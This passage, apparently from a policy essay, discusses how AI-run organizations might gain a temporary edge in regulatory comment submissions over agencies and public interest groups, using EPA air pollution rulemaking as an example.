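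Firms can also adopt new tools faster than agencies, which have to buy them through public procurement and defend their use in court. An AI-run organization's advantage in submissions would therefore be largest in the first few years. After that, it would depend more on things that AI does not make easy for the other side to get, such as private data about its own plants and meetings with officials before they propose a rule. Public interest groups had almost no such contact with the EPA before it proposed its air pollution rules, and although they could use AI to prepare for meetings, they would still need to be invited.
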